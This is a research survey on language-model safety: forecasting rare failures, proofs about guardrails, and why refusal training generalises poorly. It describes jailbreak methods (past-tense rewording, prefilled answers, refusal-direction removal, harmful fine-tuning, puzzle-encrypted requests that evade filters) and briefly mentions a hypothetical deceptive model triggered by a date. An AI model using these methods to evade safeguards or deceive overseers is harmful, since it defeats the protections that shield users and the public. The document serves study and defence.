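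If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, even a better forecasting method can't predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast the highest scores in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error.

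A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by making a prompt more likely to cause a failure.

They tested it on a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, which makes the error itself nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary training, which only taught the model to leak less, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. Both lowered the highest probability of a leak by about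 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method made the model more predictable than ordinary training did, but not safer. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training.

The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later. In longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters, the original version leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 samples, and the trained version never did. Results on the toxic prompts were weaker. The first attempts ruined the model's replies, as did ordinary safety training under the same conditions. A gentler version kept the replies normal, cut the squared error to about a third, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. None of the trained models had more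 than 8 billion parameters.

### Prompts that the sample leaves out

A forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 assumes that all of them come from the same distribution. This was true by design in Anthropic's study, since a single model wrote both sets of queries from the same instructions. For real deployments, the researchers suggest drawing the initial queries from past traffic or a small trial release. But they note that people may use a more capable model in new ways, and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which the forecasts don't account for.

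Even a small change in the mix of prompts can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest prompts, if the deployment is large enough. In the password game, restricting the evaluation to the mildest family of attacks raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error about 59-fold, but this required samples of the attacks the model would face later.

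Sometimes nobody can get such samples. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure that is extremely rare in testing could then suddenly become common. He thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that only observe its behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum give a simpler example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. An evaluation of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the evaluation misses them, the line through the ten highest scores will look the same whether or not such prompts exist, unless the other prompts' scores show signs of the problem.

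## What can and cannot be proved about guardrails

A mathematical proof can cover every possible prompt, whereas tests and forecasts cover only prompts like those that someone has sampled. Researchers have proved that some guarantees are impossible and others are achievable, but each proof depends on assumptions that may not fit a real guardrail.

### When a perfect guard can exist

A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can scan the text for each phrase, but a ban on computer programs that would ever delete a file is undecidable.

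Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. The same limit applies to telling whether a program deletes files. For any program M, someone could write a second program that simulates M without letting it touch real files, then deletes a file if M stops. The second program deletes a file exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program deletes a file could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

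Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) apply this to guardrails in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define a *guard* as a program that receives a prompt and the model's output and either blocks or passes that output. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can output any finite text given the right prompt and random choices, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

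If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run the deciding algorithm on each output. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. The following procedure then decides whether the policy forbids a given text w:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs w. The search always ends, because the model can output any text.
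2. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
3. If the guard blocks w, the policy forbids it. If the guard passes w, the policy permits it.

An exact guard makes no mistakes, so the procedure always gives the right answer and the policy is decidable. No guard can therefore be exact for an undecidable policy, even a language model larger than the one it protects.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections, but no guard for such a policy can be exact. A guard that never passes a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

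Real models, however, stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. As Amer and colleagues themselves point out, this means an exact guard exists for any policy, namely a table with the right verdict for each output. But the table may be no use to a developer. It would have far too many entries to write down, and if the general policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit.

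A ban on weapons instructions isn't obviously undecidable, since that depends on its definition. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for policies about what programs do and about which statements of arithmetic are true. They also prove it for policies about how a reader would act on a message, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that this last result is not a theorem about persuading people.

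### Harmful text in code

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already applied the undecidability argument to outputs that describe programs. They also proved a limit that holds for outputs of bounded length. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that the provider doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. It also counts an encoded harmful text as harmful if the user can decode it.

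For any harmless-looking output x and any harmful text y, some reversible transformation turns y into x, so x might be y in code. A filter that examines only x can't rule this out, so the only consistent policies are to forbid everything or to permit everything. Amer and colleagues' table is compatible with this result because their policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas here the same text can be harmful or harmless depending on what its reader can decode.

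The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds. An attacker would generally need both texts to design a transformation that turns weapons instructions into a natural-looking soup recipe, and an attacker who already has the instructions doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a transformation that doesn't depend on knowing the output. An ordinary cipher meets that requirement, but it usually produces gibberish, which a provider can block, though this would also affect people with good reasons to encode text. The provider can also inspect the prompt that describes the transformation, although Glukhov and colleagues argue that the undecidability problem returns when prompts contain programs.

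They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, controlling access and monitoring users, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. Another reason for this advice, besides the theorem, is that an attacker can combine harmless answers into something harmful.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Even if an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. The main result assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

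The best-known puzzle asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the fastest known method is to start with r and square t times in a row. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, this reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 4. If r is 2, the maker computes 2^4 = 16, while everyone else has to square ten times to get the same answer. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and a far larger t.

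In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker feeds these bits to a program that writes innocent prompts, replacing the random bits it normally uses, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter could do the same if it had enough time.

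A filter is at a disadvantage here because it has less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a provider with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. Their filter also can't look inside the model while it runs, unlike some commercial guardrails, such as the activation checks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The theorem doesn't rule out that such a check might detect the request after the model has decrypted it.

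The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that ordinary training produces them or how often a filter on a typical model would fail. Ball and colleagues built their model to look for hidden puzzles and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They answer that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Such attacks are a good reason to be careful with a model from an untrusted source, the situation they study, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that a provider has trained itself and has no reason to suspect.

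They also prove stronger versions for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, the hidden request gets past every filter that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), even one that takes longer to run than the model. These proofs assume only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, or public-key encryption, both of which are weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles.

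A similar theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that the filter cannot solve in the time it has. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

### Whether the 2026 results weaken the assumption

In 2026, AI systems made several advances in cryptography and complexity theory that are closely related to these assumptions, but the puzzle argument still holds. The squaring puzzle would fail if someone could factor n quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found cheaper attacks on RSA, an encryption system based on the same kind of number. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so a puzzle maker can use a larger n. Martin (2026),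 in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that later claims on social media that RSA had been broken were false.

*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI had posted the first refutations a month earlier. The squaring puzzle never depended on the hypothesis. Algorithms that factor numbers in less than exponential time have existed for decades, and cryptographers choose the size of n to account for them.

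A large quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle, so Ball and colleagues also point to puzzles based on *learning with errors*, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured versions of this problem in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimates that an attack on even the weakest settings of the current encryption standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

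Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards some of the other results as evidence that they are secure. Structured lattices, by contrast, now have less theoretical support, partly because of separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Those attacks take only slightly less than exponential time.

If someone broke every time-lock puzzle, the main proof would no longer apply, but that wouldn't show that good filters are easy to build.

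### Behaviours that training makes rare

Two other results concern the model's own training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Before any prompt, the bad part has a weight α, which safety training makes small. Prompt text that is more typical of the bad part than of the well-behaved part raises the bad part's weight, so the model becomes more likely to continue as the bad part would.

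They assume that each sentence of such text raises the logarithm of the bad part's odds by at least β on average, and that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad part's level or below it, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

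With α at about two in a billion (so that log(1/α) is 20), β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but a limit of five or six sentences would make most models useless for ordinary work. Standing instructions to behave well also help, but a long enough prompt can outweigh them.

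These numbers are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In one experiment, Llama 2 13B took on a disagreeable personality after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But the researchers couldn't extract the model's bad part, so they used a separately trained model in its place. Acting disagreeable is also very different from giving correct help with a weapon.

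The paper reports that β was about five times as large in a model trained on human feedback as in one without that training. This may mean that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt, though the paper offers this only as a conjecture. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely (α = 0). It also covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

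Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, examine whether training can remove a behaviour completely. They call training *support-preserving* if every output that was possible before it remains possible afterwards. If a model could give a harmful answer to a prompt before such training, it still can afterwards. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it leaves open how large the remaining chance is. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, for example, training cut a probability by 40 orders of magnitude, but the probability was still above zero.

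Dutt and colleagues claim that any filter that can query the model only a limited number of times must let through some minimum rate of harmful outputs. As stated, this can't be right, because a filter that always refuses lets no harm through. The claim needs another condition, such as requiring the filter to return one of the model's own answers.

Their experiments used filters that chose among several answers. With the simplest filter, the rate of harmful outputs from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the rate fell from 24% to 12% and then 9% with the same numbers of queries. The researchers interpret the flattening as a sign that the rate has a lower limit. But they judged harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs counted as harmful may not be, and they don't present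 the figures as definitive lower bounds.

### Guarantees against limited changes

Some proofs give positive guarantees. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced *erase-and-check*, which protects against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. The method erases tokens from the prompt in every way the guarantee covers, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

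If the attacker added no more tokens than the method can erase, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. A filter that flags the original will therefore flag that version, whatever tokens were added. The guarantee covers only requests that the filter recognises in their original form. If it recognises 90% of them, the method is certain to catch that 90% with tokens added.

The computation required depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. The figures below are for a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the attack.

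| Change covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens added anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10^20 |

The paper names running time as the method's main limitation. Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances of a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, the method would reject about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 84% with 1,811. The real increase should be smaller because errors on similar versions are not independent. The paper does report that accuracy on harmless prompts falls as the method erases more tokens, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

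Researchers have also adapted *randomised smoothing*, a technique from image classification, to language models. One version blanks out a random 90% of the tokens, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces k tokens, all the replacements are blanked out in a share 0.9^k of the copies, so the attack can't affect those copies. If the classifier flags 95% of the copies of a harmful prompt, replacing five tokens can affect at most 41% of them. At least 54% are still flagged, so the majority vote still flags the prompt. With six replacements, this is no longer guaranteed. The classifier also has to recognise harm from a tenth of the tokens. If it sees half of them, the same calculation can't guarantee the result against even one replacement.

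Neither kind of guarantee covers rewording. A reworded request may share so few tokens with the original that erasing tokens doesn't recover it and the number of replacements is far above the limit. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. To certify a guardrail against all rewordings, someone would first have to define exactly which texts have the same meaning, which is much harder than counting changed tokens.

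### What the theorems mean in practice

The impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee of perfect guardrails, but they don't show that a useful guardrail must fail often. Amer and colleagues prove that for any probability distribution over outputs, even an undecidable policy has a guard that blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. The guard passes the permitted outputs in a finite set that covers nearly all of the probability, and it blocks everything else. Nobody could label such a set in practice, but the proof shows that undecidability doesn't force a high average error rate.

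A low average error rate doesn't protect against attackers who look for the inputs on which a guardrail fails. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of adversary, rather than require that a system never produce a certain kind of output.

Developers can get exact guarantees by restricting what the system does. A chatbot that can only choose from a list of approved answers will never give an unapproved one, though it will be much less useful. For agents, Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions. If a company doesn't want an agent to transfer money, the monitor can stop every transfer just before it happens, without predicting from a program's text whether it will attempt one. This works only if the monitor detects every action and can stop it in time, and if someone has listed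 exactly which actions count as transfers.

A monitor of this kind offers much less protection against a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. In that case the harmful action is delivering the text, so the monitor has to interpret the text before the user reads it, which is the same problem a guard has.

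## How models learn to refuse and where the training fails to carry over

Before safety training, a language model will answer most harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two open models trained only to predict text, giving each 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. The rates were 0% and 2.1% for the versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse.

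The training behind this difference usually has two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect requests paired with the answers they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals. They then adjust the model to make those answers more probable, by minimising

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted answer. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.9 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.98 cuts the word's contribution to 0.02. The model therefore gets a specific correction for every word of every example.

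In the second stage, people or another model judge which of several answers is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers typically train a separate model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate model and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Both methods use judgements of whole answers, so they can correct mistakes that nobody thought to write an example about. But these judgements give no information about answers that never come up in training.

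Both stages use only the prompts in the training set, so how the model responds to any other prompt depends on how the training carries over. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that developers can't include every rewording of a harmful request, so models have to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. They often do, and refusals tend to carry over to other languages, for instance, but it is much harder to predict where refusals won't carry over.

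### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A bookshop chatbot might learn to follow customers' instructions and never to reveal how a novel ends. If a customer asks for a one-sentence summary of every chapter, the chatbot can't fully obey without revealing the ending, so its response depends on which lesson is stronger. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this problem *competing objectives* in *Jailbroken*.

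Suppose all the chatbot's examples of withholding an ending were in English, and a customer asks in Welsh. The chatbot learned Welsh from general text before safety training, so it understands the question, but it may not apply the rule. This is *mismatched generalisation*, in which a model's abilities extend to more kinds of prompt than its safety training does.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Attacks based on competing objectives add harmless instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one such attack, it failed to get harmful help on every prompt, which is good evidence that the attack had worked because following the instructions conflicted with refusing. Attacks based on mismatched generalisation put requests into unusual forms that the models could still read.

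The researchers tested their attacks on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They also tested the best attacks on another 317 requests that both models refused when asked directly. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 red-teaming requests and on more than 96% of requests overall. The researchers counted any answer on the requested topic as a success, without checking whether it was accurate.

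Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem. A larger model would still have conflicting goals, and it would gain abilities that the safety training might not cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Models have since become much harder to jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute found that this depends more on developers' effort than on the models' capability, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument.

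Mismatched generalisation could also explain why combined attacks work so well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its training. That would fit the Best-of-N experiments, where adding a second technique greatly reduced the number of attempts needed.

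### Refusals that failed in the past tense

In 2024, rewriting a harmful request as a question about the past often got a leading model to answer it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests 20 times. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests but 88% in at least one rewritten form. The share rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

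The 20 tries account for part of the increase, though a single rewriting worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. These figures use GPT-4 as the judge. With a Llama model as the judge, GPT-4o's success rate after 20 tries was 65%.

Rewriting requests in the future tense was less effective than using the past tense, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may have treated questions about the past as harmless history. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

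An older attack, which adds optimised text to a request, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o was slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at resisting the change of tense.

Once researchers had found the gap, it was easy to close. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the resulting models on 50 other requests.

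| Share of refusals in the added training data | Harmful requests answered in the past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had never seen, but it also began to refuse many harmless requests. The researchers expect that more data would improve this tradeoff. The results of zero failures come from only 50 test requests, so by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be up to about 6%.

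Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were also vulnerable at first. The attack worked on 84% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, although the answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered it as a historical question. OpenAI's input filters had the same weakness, blocking an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

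These percentages are for models now two years old. In the 2026 red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the models stopped almost all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Changing the tense is one such disguise, so it probably rarely works on them. But a developer who fixes this weakness learns little about where the next one is.

### Training that changes only the first few tokens

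Qi and colleagues found that the models they studied nearly always began refusals with the same few words. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test the effect of these openings, the researchers took the models without safety training, started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", and let the model finish it. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even without safety training, a model has learned that text with this opening usually continues as a refusal.

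Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only how an answer begins. To check whether it had done so, the researchers took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and compared the safety-trained model with the original at every token. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, and Q(v) is the probability the original model gives to it. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

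Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, at 0.9. The harmful answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But if anything gets the model past the first token, it's as likely to continue as it was before training.

The safety-trained Llama 2 gave harmful help on 42.1% of the requests when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and on 57.0% when they supplied 40. Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeated sampling works, since sooner or later an answer will begin with something other than a refusal.

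Both stages of training give models little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers have no reason to begin one with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises them.

Qi and colleagues propose writing the missing examples. They made 256 in which the model refuses after a harmful answer has begun. During training, the refusal came at the start of the answer half the time, as usual, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the rest of the time. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

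| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success by request before | Success by request after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The new version was only slightly less useful for ordinary requests. In a standard comparison, judges preferred its answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the change. But protection was strongest against the attack that most resembled the new examples, and attacks using optimised text still worked half as often as before.

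The new examples also didn't reliably protect the model against people who train it further for harmful purposes. Six small updates based on 100 harmful examples had raised the original Llama 2's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the first few tokens of its answers most. When the researchers limited how much further training could change the first five tokens, a full run on harmful examples left the share of harmful answers at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit. A company that lets customers adapt its models could impose such a limit, but people who download a model can leave it out.

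More recent training methods also suppress unsafe content later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on average across three models, presenting the examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. Still, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible when someone else has written the start of its answer.

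A model's activations may contain signs that its answer is harmful even while the model is still writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They are much easier to detect if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn in a conversation. A guardrail could use these signs to stop an answer at any point.

### The refusal direction

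A model's activations at each step of its computation form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result, r, points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. The researchers computed it at many places in each model and kept the version that affected refusals the most and everything else the least.

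They then removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction. This largely stopped refusals in all 13 open models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The attack's success depended on the model and its instructions. On 159 requests from HarmBench, removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from zero to 22.6% with its usual safety instructions and to 79.9% without them. Anyone who can download a model can delete its instructions, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open models.

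Users of a commercial chatbot can't edit its activations, but Arditi and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that adding some optimised text to the prompt weakens the same direction. The optimised attacks and the direct edit may therefore exploit the same weakness.

Later work found that refusal has a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal, instead of computing one from averages, and found infinitely many. These form *cones*, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so removing one doesn't change the effect of another. Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers of the model can combine them.

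Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

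Removing the directions showed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar ones. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped refusals much more broadly.

The extra structure doesn't make refusal hard to remove. Joad and colleagues still suppressed most of it with one well-chosen direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that made the edit more precise. On average, these lowered the models' scores on a truthfulness test by 40% less than the direction computed from averages did.

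More encouragingly, recognising harm and deciding to refuse appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the internal sign of harmfulness in place. A guardrail that reads activations could therefore catch some harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

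The refusal direction can also help testers find models that have lost their safety training. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 modified versions of three open models with the originals. It scored each version by how strongly its activations on harmful prompts pointed along the original's refusal direction. The scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that each version did not answer. But among the models used to calibrate the score, one Gemma version had activations that pointed less strongly along the direction than the original's, and it still gave fewer harmful answers (7.6% compared with 23.0%). A good score therefore can't replace a test of what the model writes.

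Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. The later studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and large commercial models may have a different internal structure.

### How refusals change with the wording

Small changes in wording can also change how a model treats a harmless request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (December 2025) with about 10,000 harmless prompts, many of which look risky. They started from 2,000 prompts and reworded each one five times, aiming to keep its meaning.

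For every prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They gave each pair a confusion score:

score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift measures how much the model's representations of the words differ between the two prompts. Probability shift measures the difference in the probability the model assigned to each word, and perplexity contrast compares how well the model predicted each prompt as a whole. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts whose average score over the five pairs is at least 0.75.

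| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but about 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with only two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses consistently.

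That conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast between the two models is probably exaggerated. Their average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and most scores were close to those averages. Because the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average, a modest difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in the confusion rate. The score also measures how differently a model processes two prompts, not whether they mean the same thing. The share of rewording groups in which a model accepts some versions and refuses others would be easier to interpret.

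Among Mistral's refusals, the confusion rate was about 59% for one group of low-risk rewordings and 28% for a group with riskier wording. The model may be more consistent when a prompt looks dangerous, but the riskier group contained only about 18 refusals.

The study covers only harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how often rewording a harmful request gets a model to help. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of harmful requests could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. After a refusal, an attacker can try different words, just as a biologist with a harmless question can.

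### Plain requests and jailbreaks in current models

Current models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but they vary much more in how well they resist jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra did almost as well on OpenAI's biological jailbreak prompts as on ordinary biological requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the jailbreak prompts. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5.

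Plain and jailbreak scores differ largely because of how developers choose the prompts. Plain requests resemble the examples used to train the model to refuse, whereas jailbreak prompts have usually already worked against an earlier model. To test whether Astra's training carries over, OpenAI took half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also chose this program, but Astra's high score suggests that the model learned more than how to recognise one attacker's style.

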